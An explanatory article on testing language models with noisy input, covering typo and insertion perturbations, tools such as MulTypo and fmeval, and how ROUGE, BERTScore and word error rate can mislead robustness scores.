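# Testing language models on noisy text: typos, irrelevant insertions and what similarity scores show

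## What does a test with noisy input compare?

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece. It reads the text so far, computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This picking is known as sampling, and it usually involves chance. The operator can adjust how much: a lower "temperature", as AWS's *What are foundation model evaluations?* explains, makes a model's responses less random. (AWS, or Amazon Web Services, is Amazon's cloud-computing business.)

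Summarization is one of the most common tasks people give language models. The model shortens a long text while keeping its main points. Summaries are hard to check because a document can have many acceptable ones.

Input noise means typos, formatting errors or irrelevant text in what a model reads. A test of how well a model copes with it usually has four steps. First, the model summarizes a clean text, producing the clean summary. Second, the tester applies a perturbation, a rule for turning a clean input into a noisy one, such as replacing some letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. Third, the model summarizes the perturbed text under the same instructions and settings, producing the noisy-input summary. Fourth, the tester scores the comparison between the two summaries as a number. Testers repeat these steps over many documents, often with several perturbed copies of each.

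The test assumes that a small error in the input should not have a big effect on a model's output. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval*, Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues (2024) base this assumption on people's ability to read past typing errors with little trouble. The assumption holds only if the perturbation is meaning-preserving, that is, if it leaves the correct output unchanged. A typo that turns "not" into "now" fails this condition, so a model that then writes a different summary has not made an error.

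Real input is often noisy. People leave typos in the questions they type on phones. Speech recognition software gets words wrong, and the model receives the transcript uncorrected. Text copied from a whole web page includes menus, cookie notices and advertisements. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts scanned pages into text, garbles words when a photocopy is faint or a page is crooked. A model may do worse on such input than on clean test documents, and a tester who uses only clean documents will not find out.

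Scanned pages motivated an early study of this kind, *Summarization of Noisy Documents* (Jing, Lopresti and Shih, 2003). The researchers made ten noisy versions of each of four news articles, which were 200 to 800 words long. Five versions came from paper: a plain printout, a fax, a photocopy that was too dark, one that was too light, and a page lying skewed on the scanner. For the other five, a program deleted, inserted or substituted single characters at rates from 5% to 25%. An automatic summarizer that copied out key sentences then summarized every version, and the researchers measured what share of the words in each automatic summary also occurred in a human-made summary of the clean article.

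The share was 0.85 for the clean articles, 0.55 at 5% character noise and 0.18 at 25%. The scanned versions did better than the ones with character noise, ranging from 0.62 for the light photocopies to 0.86 for the plain printouts, which did no worse than the clean text.

Misspellings alone could account for the whole fall from 0.85 to 0.55. The summarizer copied sentences as they stood, misspellings included, and a misspelt word matches nothing in the human summary. Jing and colleagues saw this problem and also measured the damage to the articles themselves. At the 5% rate, only 61% of the words in the noisy articles still occurred in the originals. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.61 gives 0.52, a little below the observed 0.55. The summarizer may therefore have picked much the same sentences as before, but four articles are too few to support a firmer conclusion. The case shows that a score can depend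 heavily on which texts the tester compares.

### Quality change and output-to-output similarity

There are two different comparisons a tester can make.

Measuring quality change requires a reference summary, usually written by a person. The tester scores the summaries of the clean and noisy inputs against this reference and takes the difference between the two scores, without comparing the two summaries directly.

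Output-to-output similarity compares the summary of the clean text directly with the summary of the noisy text, without a reference. This takes much less work because nobody has to write a reference first, and a tester can run it on any text, including a company's own documents. IBM's *Natural Robustness metric*, for example, compares a model's responses to perturbed inputs with its response to the original input. By default it samples only five records from the test data, which is a small sample for judging a model.

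Output-to-output similarity does not show which output is better, or whether either is good. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers, says the method treats the output for the original input as a proxy for the correct answer, and warns that stable responses mean little if they are wrong. If a model produces the same false summary from the clean and the noisy text, the similarity score is perfect. If the clean summary contains a mistake and the noisy-input summary avoids it, the score goes down.

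Jing and colleagues discussed whether the person who writes a reference summary should see the clean text or the noisy one. They argued for the clean text because readers want a fluent, clean summary whatever the state of the source. They also noted that people already found it hard to recover what the articles meant at 10% character noise, so a human summary of the noisy version might not be available.

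### How fmeval computes the change

Amazon's fmeval, the open-source library that Schwöbel and colleagues describe, makes both comparisons. It measures how much the quality of the output changes for summarization, question answering and classification, where the test data include correct answers or reference summaries. For open-ended generation, where the model continues a piece of text and no correct continuation exists, it measures how much the output itself changes.

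For summaries the calculation runs as follows. Let s be the score of the clean summary against the reference. The library makes P perturbed copies of the document, has the model summarize each, and scores each of those summaries against the same reference, which gives the scores s₁ to s_P. The result is the average size of the difference:

Δs = (1/P) × ( |s − s₁| + |s − s₂| + … + |s − s_P| )

The vertical bars mean absolute value: the size of a difference with its plus or minus sign removed.

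The library repeats the calculation for three scores. ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that the summary shares with the reference. METEOR also counts synonyms and different endings of the same word as matches. BERTScore matches words by the similarity of the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent them inside a language model. One experiment therefore gives three values of Δs, which can differ. Schwöbel and colleagues give a toy example in which the reference is "It is fall." The summaries "It is autumn." and "It is summer." each share two of its three words, so word overlap gives both 0.67. METEOR gives them 0.99 and 0.64, and BERTScore gives them 0.98 and 0.93. If a model wrote "autumn" from the clean text and "summer" from the noisy text, the noise would have made the summary false, and the quality change would be 0 by word overlap, 0.35 by METEOR and 0.05 by BERTScore.

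For open-ended text, the library uses word error rate, a measure from speech recognition. It is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the first text into the second, divided by the number of words in the first. Turning "this is a cat" into "this is a dog" takes one substitution in four words, so the rate is 0.25. Identical texts have a rate of 0.

In speech recognition, the first text is a correct transcript, so the rate counts errors. When both texts are outputs of a language model, there is no correct transcript, so the word "error" is misleading. Replacing "cat" with "feline" would also give a rate of 0.25, though it changes nothing of substance. The rate can also exceed 1, as Kolena's *WER, CER, and MER* points out. If the clean output is "The meeting is Tuesday" and the noisy-input output is "The meeting is Tuesday at noon in the large main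 hall downstairs", the rate is eight insertions divided by four words, or 2.0. If the two outputs are swapped, the rate is eight deletions divided by twelve words, or 0.67. A model that becomes wordier under noise therefore looks less stable than one that becomes terser, even when the same two texts are compared.

The library calls both measurements "semantic robustness", and AWS's *Using prompt datasets and available evaluation dimensions in model evaluation jobs* uses the same name. A reader who sees the figure 0.25 under this name has to find out which task produced it. For summaries, it would mean that the score against the reference changed by a quarter of the whole scale, which is a large change. For open-ended text, it would mean that about one word in four was different, and two good answers to the same question could easily differ that much.

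### Signed and absolute change

The vertical bars in the formula keep increases and decreases in the score from cancelling out. For example, if a clean summary scores 0.40 and three noisy-input summaries score 0.36, 0.44 and 0.40, the changes are −0.04, +0.04 and 0, and their mean is 0. With the signs removed, the changes are 0.04, 0.04 and 0, and their mean is 0.027. It is therefore correct to say both that noise made no difference to quality on average and that it moved the score by an average of 0.027 in one direction or the other.

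The absolute mean cannot separate this harmless wobble from a steady loss, or from a steady gain:

| Scores of three noisy-input summaries (clean score 0.40) | Signed mean change | Absolute mean change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36, 0.44, 0.40 | 0 | 0.027 |
| 0.37, 0.37, 0.38 | −0.027 | 0.027 |
| 0.43, 0.43, 0.42 | +0.027 | 0.027 |

These three models are equally robust by fmeval's formula, but one gets worse with noisy input while another gets better, which someone choosing between them would surely want to know.

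Yet Schwöbel and colleagues call the number a performance drop in their case study. A sample report in the same paper shows that it can also include gains. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one weak model had a clean exact-match score of 0.0 and a change after perturbation of 0.004. The score can't fall below zero, so the change must consist of gains. On a more lenient metric, which gives credit for partly matching words, the same model scored 0.075 on the clean questions and had a mean absolute change of 0.096. Losses could account for at most 0.075 of that change, so at least 0.021 came from answers that scored higher with the typos.

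The absolute mean also needs care because any change in a document's score, up or down, increases it, whatever the cause. Because of sampling, a model may write two different summaries of the same clean text, and those may well score differently against the reference. Some part of any absolute change would therefore appear even without input noise. In a signed mean, this run-to-run variation tends to cancel out over many documents, but large gains on some documents can also offset large losses on others. Both means come from the same scores, so a tester can report both without running more tests.

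### Bedrock's percentage

AWS has also sold these evaluations as a managed service, SageMaker Clarify. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, AWS closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, and lists the evaluations in Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies, among the replacements. Bedrock computes robustness slightly differently.

For summaries, as AWS's *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock* sets out, the robustness score is a percentage:

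(Delta BERTScore / BERTScore) × 100

Delta BERTScore is the difference in BERTScore between the perturbed and the original prompt. Bedrock perturbs each prompt about five times, and a lower percentage means a more robust model. For general text generation, Bedrock uses word error rate, as fmeval does. The documentation does not specify whether the difference in BERTScore keeps its sign. If 0.40 and the three noisy scores from the first row of the table were BERTScores, the result would be 6.7% with absolute differences and 0% with signed ones. The absolute reading seems more likely, since AWS's documentation for fmeval explicitly describes an absolute difference. The performance drop rate that Weights & Biases describes is the clean score minus the mean of the noisy scores, divided by the clean score and expressed as a signed percentage.

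The case study by Schwöbel and colleagues suggests a reason to divide by the clean score. They tested seven anonymized models on question answering and found that the more accurate models broadly showed larger absolute changes. A model that seldom answers correctly will look steady simply because its score can't fall far. Dividing by the clean score corrects for this, and on that relative measure one of the most accurate models was the most robust.

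Dividing by the clean score breaks down when that score is small. For the weak model on BoolQ, the lenient score gives a change of 128%, and exact match gives no percentage because the divisor is zero. Even with ordinary scores, choosing whether to divide can reverse a ranking. AWS's *Going beyond vibes* reports Bedrock results for five models, now old, on a small set of questions about an invented charity. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the best robustness figure, 13.4%, and an accuracy score of 0.503. Amazon Nova Lite came third, with 15.4% and 0.414. Multiplying each model's two figures gives absolute changes of roughly 0.067 and 0.064, so without the division Nova Lite would be slightly ahead. These results are only approximate, and the gap is so small that it could disappear on a second run. The post cautions that the values can shift because the models do not always give the same output. A buyer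 should therefore give little weight to the difference of two percentage points.

Percentages also can't be compared directly across tasks. Those five figures are based on word overlap with short answers, where scores vary widely. On BERTScore, changing "autumn" to "summer" in the toy example lowers the score only from 0.98 to 0.93, or 5%. A robustness score of 5% for a summary can therefore mean that the noise turned a right statement into a wrong one. The documents differ as well. AWS's *Model evaluation task types in Amazon Bedrock* lists Gigaword, a collection of short news texts, as the built-in data for summarization, while the fmeval paper uses government reports that average more than 9,000 words, with reference summaries of about 550. A few typos affect a much larger share of a short text than of a long report.

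### Equal scores, different summaries

Two summaries can also earn the same score for different reasons, which is a deeper limit of quality change than the problem of how to subtract one score from another.

For example, a model might be asked to summarize a report of a town council meeting. The first half of the report is about a bridge, the second half is about parking, and the reference summary is "The council approved the new bridge. It also raised the parking fee." From the clean text the model writes "The council approved the new bridge." From the noisy text it writes "It also raised the parking fee." Each summary contains six of the twelve words in the reference, so each scores 0.50 on word overlap. Each also contains five of the reference's eleven pairs of neighbouring words, so the summaries tie on that measure too. The quality change is therefore zero, whether it is signed, absolute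 or a percentage.

The two summaries share only the word "the". Turning one into the other takes five substitutions in six words, a word error rate of 0.83. A reader relying on the summary would learn about the bridge only if the model had summarized the clean text.

Two summaries can be equally far from the reference and still differ from each other, just as two towns can each lie 100 kilometres from the capital and be 200 kilometres apart. Counted in word edits, the distance between the summaries is at least the difference between their distances to the reference and at most the sum. Here each summary is six insertions away from the reference, so they could be anywhere from zero to twelve edits apart, and they are five apart. ROUGE and BERTScore are not distances in this strict sense, but with any scorer that always gives the same text the same score, a nonzero quality change means that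 the output has changed, while a quality change of zero does not show that it stayed the same.

It is also wrong to infer from a changed output that the noise did harm. Suppose the model had summarised the noisy text as "Councillors backed a new bridge and higher parking charges." This is clearly better than the clean summary, which left out parking, because it covers both decisions. But turning the six-word clean summary into this one takes eight word edits, a word error rate of 1.33, which is higher than the rate for the summary that dropped the bridge. A tester who had only these output-to-output rates would wrongly rank the better summary as the more harmful change.

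Adding the reference does not solve the problem here, at least if the score is a plain word count. The better summary shares only three of twelve words with the reference ("new", "bridge" and "parking"), so it scores 0.25, while the clean summary scores 0.50. The quality change is therefore a loss of half the score, although a reader would see an improvement.

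## How is noise added without changing what the text says?

All of these comparisons rely on the assumption that the noisy text should have the same summary as the clean text. Whether it should depends on how the tester added the noise.

The simplest perturbations change a few characters or spaces. Applied to the sentence "The council approved the new bridge.", they can give these results:

| Perturbation | Result |
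|---|---|
| Insert a letter | The counciol approved the new bridge. |
| Delete a letter | The council aproved the new bridge. |
| Substitute any letter | The council apprqved the new bridge. |
| Substitute a neighbouring key | The council approvwd the new bridge. |
| Transpose two letters | The coucnil approved the new bridge. |
| Capitalize letters at random | The coUncil aPprovEd the new bRidge. |
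| Remove a space | The council approvedthe new bridge. |
| Add a space | The coun cil approved the new bridge. |

People read all eight with little trouble, but a language model may not, because it receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A familiar word such as "approved" can be a single token, while "approvwd" breaks into several pieces that seldom occurred together in the model's training text. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, gives this as the common mechanism behind a catalogue of 68 perturbations from IBM's research division. Some are invisible on the screen, such as replacing the Latin letter "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic one, which changes the tokens.

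One reason for the catalogue is that studies use the word "typos" for different edits, which makes their numbers hard to compare. The order of edits also affects the result. Capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", while removing the space first gives "Helloworld". When a perturbation involves chance, the tester can set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so that others can reproduce the noisy text exactly.

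### How MulTypo imitates typing

People who mistype a letter tend to hit a neighbouring key, so replacing letters at random doesn't imitate typing errors well. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors on the keyboard layouts of twelve languages.

The tester sets a typo rate, and MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words and rounds the result to get the number of typos. A six-word text gets one typo at a rate of 0.1 and four at 0.7. MulTypo then adds the typos one at a time, making three random choices for each.

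It first picks a word, with probability proportional to the square root of its length, because errors are more common in long words. In the sentence about the bridge, "approved" has a 22% chance of being picked and each three-letter word has a 13% chance. After a typo, the word's weight halves, so a second typo in the same word is possible but less likely.

Next it picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of zero, because people seldom get it wrong. The weights rise evenly from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last. In "bridge", the final "e" has a 27% chance of being picked and the "r" has a 13% chance.

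Finally, MulTypo picks the kind of error: insertion with a probability of 15.25%, or substitution, deletion or transposition with a probability of 28.25% each. Inserted and substituted letters come only from the keys immediately left and right, so "e" can become "w" or "r" but never "d". MulTypo transposes two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, on the theory that such errors happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It can change "council" to "coucnil" but not "bridge" to "brigde", because the left hand types both "d" and "g". If an edit would leave the word unchanged, MulTypo tries another kind.

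To check whether the typos looked realistic, the researchers showed people 30 sentences with typos. Half came from MulTypo and half from a simpler program that made the same four kinds of error without regard to keyboard layout. At least 15 people per language judged each sentence natural or unnatural. On average, English readers rated 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the simpler program's. MulTypo scored significantly higher in eleven of the twelve languages. In Arabic, it scored 6.0 and the simpler program scored 6.6.

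MulTypo's errors are thus more believable than random ones, but English readers still rejected a third of its sentences, partly because of the typo rate. Readers found sentences less natural as the rate rose, and a third of the sentences had seven typos for every ten words, which few people would leave in a message. MulTypo also simulates only errors made on physical keyboards. Phones produce different errors, partly because autocorrect replaces a misspelt word with a correctly spelt wrong one.

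### Korean and Japanese

MulTypo's rules treat each keystroke as one character on the screen. But in Korean, a writer types letters called jamo, and the computer combines them into syllable blocks. The block 감 ("gam") takes three keystrokes. If the writer misses the last one, the screen shows 가 ("ga"), which is also a valid syllable. If the keystrokes come in the wrong order, the letters can appear separately, as in ㄱㅁㅏ. A program that edits whole blocks would not reproduce either error.

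*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) therefore takes the syllable blocks apart before adding errors. Its program replaces a jamo with one from a nearby key, drops the consonant at the end of a syllable, repeats a jamo, changes the order or removes the spaces between words. A dropped final consonant is especially hard to detect because the result is always a well-formed syllable. For example, 감기 (a cold) becomes 가기 (going).

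Japanese writers commonly type the sound of a word in Roman letters, and software called an input method editor (IME) converts it into Japanese script. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, show how a small typing error can garble the converted text. Typing "sanka" should produce 参加, "participation". If the last two letters are swapped, the software receives "sanak" and may produce the meaningless 三亜k. To imitate such errors, the researchers convert Japanese text into Roman letters, swap or replace some of the letters, and convert the result back.

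A writer can also type "sanka" correctly but accept the wrong suggestion, 酸化, which sounds the same as the intended word but means "oxidation". The researchers imitate this error with lists of words that share a pronunciation. The error is realistic, but it changes the sentence's literal meaning, and a reader can recover the intended word only from context. Two milder errors come from the keyboard's mode. A writer may type English words while Japanese input is on, which turns "minecraft" into みねcらft, or type letters or digits in a wider form.

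### What a noise rate counts

Suppose a program alters each character with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. A five-letter word survives intact with a probability of 0.95⁵ = 0.77, so the program damages about 23% of such words. In general, for a character rate p and a word of L letters:

share of words damaged = 1 − (1 − p)^L

At the same 5% rate, the share of damaged words is 14% for three-letter words and 40% for ten-letter words. Long words, which often carry the content of a sentence, are the most likely to be damaged. At a 25% rate, three quarters of five-letter words are damaged. Jing and colleagues measured a 39% loss of matching words at the 5% rate, which is more than the formula gives for five-letter words. Edits to spaces, which join or split words, may explain part of the difference.

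MulTypo's rate is the number of typos per word, so a 10% rate adds much less noise than changing 10% of characters. In a text of 1,000 five-letter words, MulTypo at 10% makes 100 typos, while a program that changes 5% of characters alters about 250 letters. Changing about 2% of characters would be enough to damage one five-letter word in ten. Lee and Lee instead use rates from 5% to 25% of syllable blocks. Readers can't tell how noisy a text was from "5% noise" unless the report names the unit.

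The result can also depend on which words the noise affects. Lee and Lee made two more versions of their whole test with new random choices. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.07 percentage points, and the largest spread in any single condition was 0.57 points. But their test has 35,030 questions. In a test with five documents, one typo in a crucial word could change the average considerably, so a small test needs several noisy copies of each document.

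### Inserted text

Inserting irrelevant text leaves every original word intact, so it cannot garble a number or a name. The tester has to decide where the inserted text comes from, where to put it and how much to add.

In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used lines of Python code, emojis, web addresses and sentences from unrelated web pages as noise. They put each piece between two sentences, at a random position. Such material turns up in real documents, such as work chats where people paste code and web addresses.

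Noise inserted at random positions is easy to reproduce, but the unrelated text on real web pages tends to come in clumps, with the menu at the top and links to other articles at the end. To test how a model handles copied web pages, a tester should put the noise in those places.

Krishna and colleagues measure the amount by the noise fraction, the number of added tokens divided by the total number after insertion. If a document has n tokens and the tester adds a, the fraction is

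f = a / (n + a), and therefore a = n × f / (1 − f)

The noise fraction is the share of the final text that is noise, so a 1,000-token document needs 53 added tokens for 5%, 111 for 10%, 333 for 25% and 1,000 for 50%. Adding half the original length, or 500 tokens, gives a noise fraction of only 33%. High fractions can make a document longer than the model's input limit. If the software then cuts off the end, the model loses part of the original text, and the test no longer measures the effect of irrelevant text alone.

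The same number of tokens can be easy or hard to ignore, depending on what they say. The examples below could all appear in the report of the council meeting:

| Inserted text | Example | Should the summary change? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless string | A web address or a row of emojis | No |
| Off-topic sentence | "Bake the loaf for forty minutes." | No, as it plainly does not belong |
| Sentence on the same topic | "The council rejected an earlier bridge in 2019." | Perhaps, as it looks like part of the report |
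| Instruction | "(Cut this to one line before printing.)" | No, as the note is for someone else |

This order ranks insertions by how easily a reader could mistake them for part of the document or the task, which may not match how much harm they do. Krishna and colleagues found that lines of code were more damaging than web addresses or emojis, even though code means little to most readers of a news story.

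Instructions are a special kind of noise because models are meant to follow them. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of such noise called DistractionIF. Each item has one real task, such as translating or polishing a text, and three stray instructions inside that text. The researchers draw these from a list of more than 40, including requests for a certain format or language, and disguise them as editorial notes, forwarded messages or leftovers from a program's interface. The stray instructions aren't meant to do harm, unlike those in prompt injection, where an attacker hides commands in a document.

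### Does the meaning survive?

Two wrong digits can turn 15 mg into 50 mg, and so can speech recognition software that transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". MulTypo's keyboard rules exclude the slip between "now" and "not", because "w" and "t" are not neighbouring keys, but they allow other typos that change the meaning. For example, they allow swaps of two letters typed with different hands, which can turn "united" into "untied" or a "causal link" into a "casual link".

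In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often prompts keep their meaning when typos are added. They ran 45 prompts from six tests through MulTypo at three typo rates. Two members of the team compared every result with the original, and a third settled disagreements. A prompt passed only if it kept both its overall meaning and the information needed for the task. On average over the six tests, 88.3% passed at a typo rate of 0.1, 76.7% at 0.4 and 63.3% at 0.7.

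Even the mildest setting spoiled nearly 12% of the prompts. On a test with right and wrong answers, the spoiled prompts alone could lower a model's accuracy by up to 12 points, or up to 37 points at the highest rate, even if misspellings had no effect on it. These percentages are rough, since there were 45 prompts at each rate, but they are large enough that a fall in scores shouldn't be attributed entirely to the model.

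Lighter noise preserves meaning better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) reports a user study in which each sample had only one to three perturbations of kinds that should not affect the meaning. On average, participants found that 94% of the samples were understandable and still meant the same. In both studies, people saw the clean text beside the noisy text, which makes garbled words easier to read, so both sets of figures may be too high.

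Replacing whole words is more likely to change a text's meaning than misspelling them. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) examined two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that swap words for similar ones to make a model fail. People rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below the 4 that the paper proposes as a minimum. The low ratings are not very surprising, since changing a text's meaning is an easy way to change a model's answer.

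A language model can do the checking more cheaply. Tran used Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, to judge whether pairs of clean and perturbed texts meant the same. It judged every pair equivalent when the noise was a change to layout, an equivalent form such as a different quotation mark, or extra characters at the beginning and end. For word-level noise, which includes typos, it judged 74% of pairs equivalent. The sample had only six source texts, so the percentages show little more than that the method works. The model also gave low scores to character changes such as look-alike letters, which Tran holds that a reader would still understand. A model that cannot read the noisy text may report that its meaning has changed, so the checker has the same weakness that the test is meant to detect.

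Inserted text raises a different problem because it preserves the original meaning but adds new content. Suppose a tester inserts a paragraph about a school closure into the report on the bridge and the parking fee. A summary that mentions the closure is faithful to the document the model received, but it scores lower than one that omits the closure when both are compared with a reference summary of the clean report. A good summary should clearly omit a stray web address, but it is much less clear that it should omit unrelated sentences when they make up half the document, as they do at a noise fraction of 50%.

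### Safeguards

A tester can protect the words that matter most from noise. Zhao and colleagues exclude digits and number words from MulTypo's typos, and accept that this makes the noise slightly less realistic, since people do mistype numbers. The protection is crude because MulTypo skips any word that contains an entry from its list. In English, it never misspells "money", which contains "one", or "often", which contains "ten". The list also omits "half", "third" and "dozen". A tester working with medical or legal documents would want to add names, negations and units of measurement, which the list doesn't cover either.

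Protection cannot prevent every change in meaning, so people should read at least a sample of the noisy texts. It would be better to show them only the noisy text, ask what it says, and then compare their answer with the original. Texts whose meaning has changed should not simply stay in the average. Liu and colleagues suggest a further analysis restricted to the items that preserve the task, which would show whether the model still does worse on them.

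Before running the model, the tester should also write down what counts as a correct output for the noisy text. For example, the tester should decide whether a summary should copy a misspelt surname or correct it, and whether it may mention inserted text. The tester can then put the same rules in the model's instructions, for example by asking for a summary that leaves out advertisements and menus, so that the model doesn't lose marks for breaking a rule it never received.

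In DistractionIF, for example, every item comes with a reference answer and five yes-or-no criteria: one for carrying out the task, one for not following each of the three stray instructions, and one for the format. An output must meet all five. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the texts, answers and criteria together, and Su and colleagues then checked every item's criteria by hand. About 2% needed correction, mostly because of ambiguous wording.

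### Synthetic and real errors

With synthetic noise, the tester can choose how much to add and knows exactly which words changed. But the errors are only as realistic as the program's model of how people type, which is a reason to collect real people's errors.

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected misspellings from Wikipedia, which keeps every earlier version of its articles. They compared successive versions and looked for pairs of removed and added words that differed by a single inserted, deleted or substituted character. From 320,000 pages they obtained 9,370 such pairs for English, 15,000 for German and smaller or similar numbers for Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish. They called the collection WikiTypo. To make a test sentence noisy, a program replaces some of its words with misspelt versions from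 WikiTypo. By default it changes up to a fifth of the words but no more than four. That limit suits single sentences, but four misspellings in a 1,000-word document would barely test a model.

The collection contains real typos, but they are not a representative sample of human error. The search looks for one-letter differences, so it misses transpositions such as "teh" for "the", which are usually counted as two substitutions. Transpositions make up more than a quarter of MulTypo's errors. The search also picks up changes that correct no typo, such as "color" to "colour" or "bridge" to "bridges". Misspelt names are rare in the collection, so Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used simulated keyboard errors for a test made up largely of names. The collection also contains only errors that the writer of an encyclopedia article failed to catch, and such a writer is likely to take more care than someone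 typing a question to a chatbot.

Zhao and colleagues added typos from MulTypo, WikiTypo and their own simpler program to the same test questions at equal rates. MulTypo's typos were usually the least harmful. The model scored highest with them in 12 of the 15 comparisons in the paper's figures, although Zhao and colleagues describe MulTypo's effect as generally between those of the other two. Part of the reason may be that WikiTypo sometimes replaces a word with another real word of different meaning, as they note. It may also matter that MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, since its advantage over WikiTypo was largest on mathematics problems. A model that does well with MulTypo's typos may therefore do less well with errors from Wikipedia.

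Testers can also use collected errors to check a synthetic method. Lee and Lee compared their five types with 729,755 errors marked in a collection of real Korean keyboard and voice input, and found that the types covered 96.2% of them. The types therefore leave out few kinds of error, but the test doesn't reflect how often each kind occurs. Among the keyboard errors, 43.5% involved a missing space and only 3.9% a change in the order of jamo, yet each type has the same number of questions. Missing spaces did the models little harm, while changes of order did a lot, so a plain average over the five types would overstate the damage from typical Korean typing. To estimate that damage, a tester should weight each type by how often people make it.

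## What do ROUGE and BERTScore register, and what do they miss?

ROUGE and BERTScore are common measures of how similar two texts are. After a model has summarized both the clean text and the noisy one, a tester can use either measure to compare a summary with a reference summary or the two summaries with each other.

Suppose a model summarizes a clinical trial report as "The drug did not reduce deaths in the trial." Given a noisy copy of the report, it drops one word and reverses the finding, writing "The drug did reduce deaths in the trial." Another model given the same noisy copy might write a faithful paraphrase, "Mortality was no lower among patients given the medicine." A tester would want the paraphrase to score high and the reversal to score low, but the simplest version of ROUGE gives the paraphrase 0.11 and the reversal 0.94.

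### Counting shared words

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of scores for grading machine-written summaries against human-written ones. Most of them count n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. Lin's formula is

ROUGE-N = n-grams that the two texts share / n-grams in the reference

This is a form of recall, the share of the reference that the summary reproduces. Precision is the share of the summary that also occurs in the reference. F1 combines the two:

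F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For n-grams, F1 is twice the number shared, divided by the total number in both texts. Unlike the word error rate, it is therefore the same whichever text serves as the reference. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, F1 is the version that papers most often report, but this choice had no empirical basis.

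The clean summary of the trial has nine words. The reversed one drops "not", and its eight words all occur in the clean summary. Precision is therefore 8/8, recall is 8/9, and the ROUGE-1 F1 is 16/17, or 0.94. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, and the clean summary has eight pairs while the reversed one has seven. Dropping "not" replaces "did not" and "not reduce" with "did reduce", so six pairs match and F1 is 12/15, or 0.80.

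ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the reference has m words and the summary has n, then

recall = LCS / m, precision = LCS / n

F = (1 + β²) × recall × precision / (recall + β² × precision)

The number β sets how much recall counts, and β = 1 gives F1. The reversed summary keeps its eight words in their original order, so its ROUGE-L F1 is also 0.94. The table gives F1 for several changes to the clean summary:

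| Noisy-input summary | Effect on the meaning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug did reduce deaths in the trial | Reversed | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| The drug did not reduce deaths | Slightly less detailed | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| The trial did not reduce deaths in the drug | Turned into nonsense | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Mortality was no lower among patients given the medicine | Unchanged | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

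Leaving out "in the trial" does much less harm than leaving out "not", but it lowers the ROUGE score more because it removes three words instead of one. The paraphrase shares only the word "the" with the clean summary.

The nonsense sentence gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it contains exactly the same words as the clean summary. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L partly account for word order, but neither does so reliably. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares one word pair with the reference, "the gunman". ROUGE-L separates them, giving 0.75 to the first and 0.50 to the second. But it gives 0.50 to "the gunman police killed" as well, because it counts only one longest sequence of matching words in the same order and ignores the other matches.

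Language models do make errors of this kind. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) reprints a news story about Brady Olson, a teacher who tackled a student gunman. A model wrote in its summary that Olson opened fire.

A good summary can score low because it paraphrases, but also because people disagree about what a summary should contain. Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to mark the important sentences in each of 100 news articles, which averaged about 17 sentences. At least three of the five agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article. When each article came with three questions that the summary had to answer, the figure rose to 1.4. Two competent summaries can therefore differ in content as well as wording, so a low ROUGE score against one person's summary is weak evidence that the model did badly.

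### Matching words by their vectors

BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) measures how similar tokens are instead of counting exact matches. It first feeds each text to a language model such as BERT, which produces a vector for every token. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "fall" gets one vector in a sentence about autumn and another in a sentence about ladders.

The program then compares every token in one text with every token in the other by cosine similarity:

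cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

BERTScore then uses greedy matching, which pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already paired. Recall is the average of these similarities over the reference tokens, and precision is the average over the summary tokens. F1 combines the two as before.

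The following matrix compares "not reduce deaths", from the clean summary, with "reduce deaths", from the reversed one. The numbers are invented.

| | reduce | deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **not** | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| **reduce** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| **deaths** | 0.71 | 0.97 |

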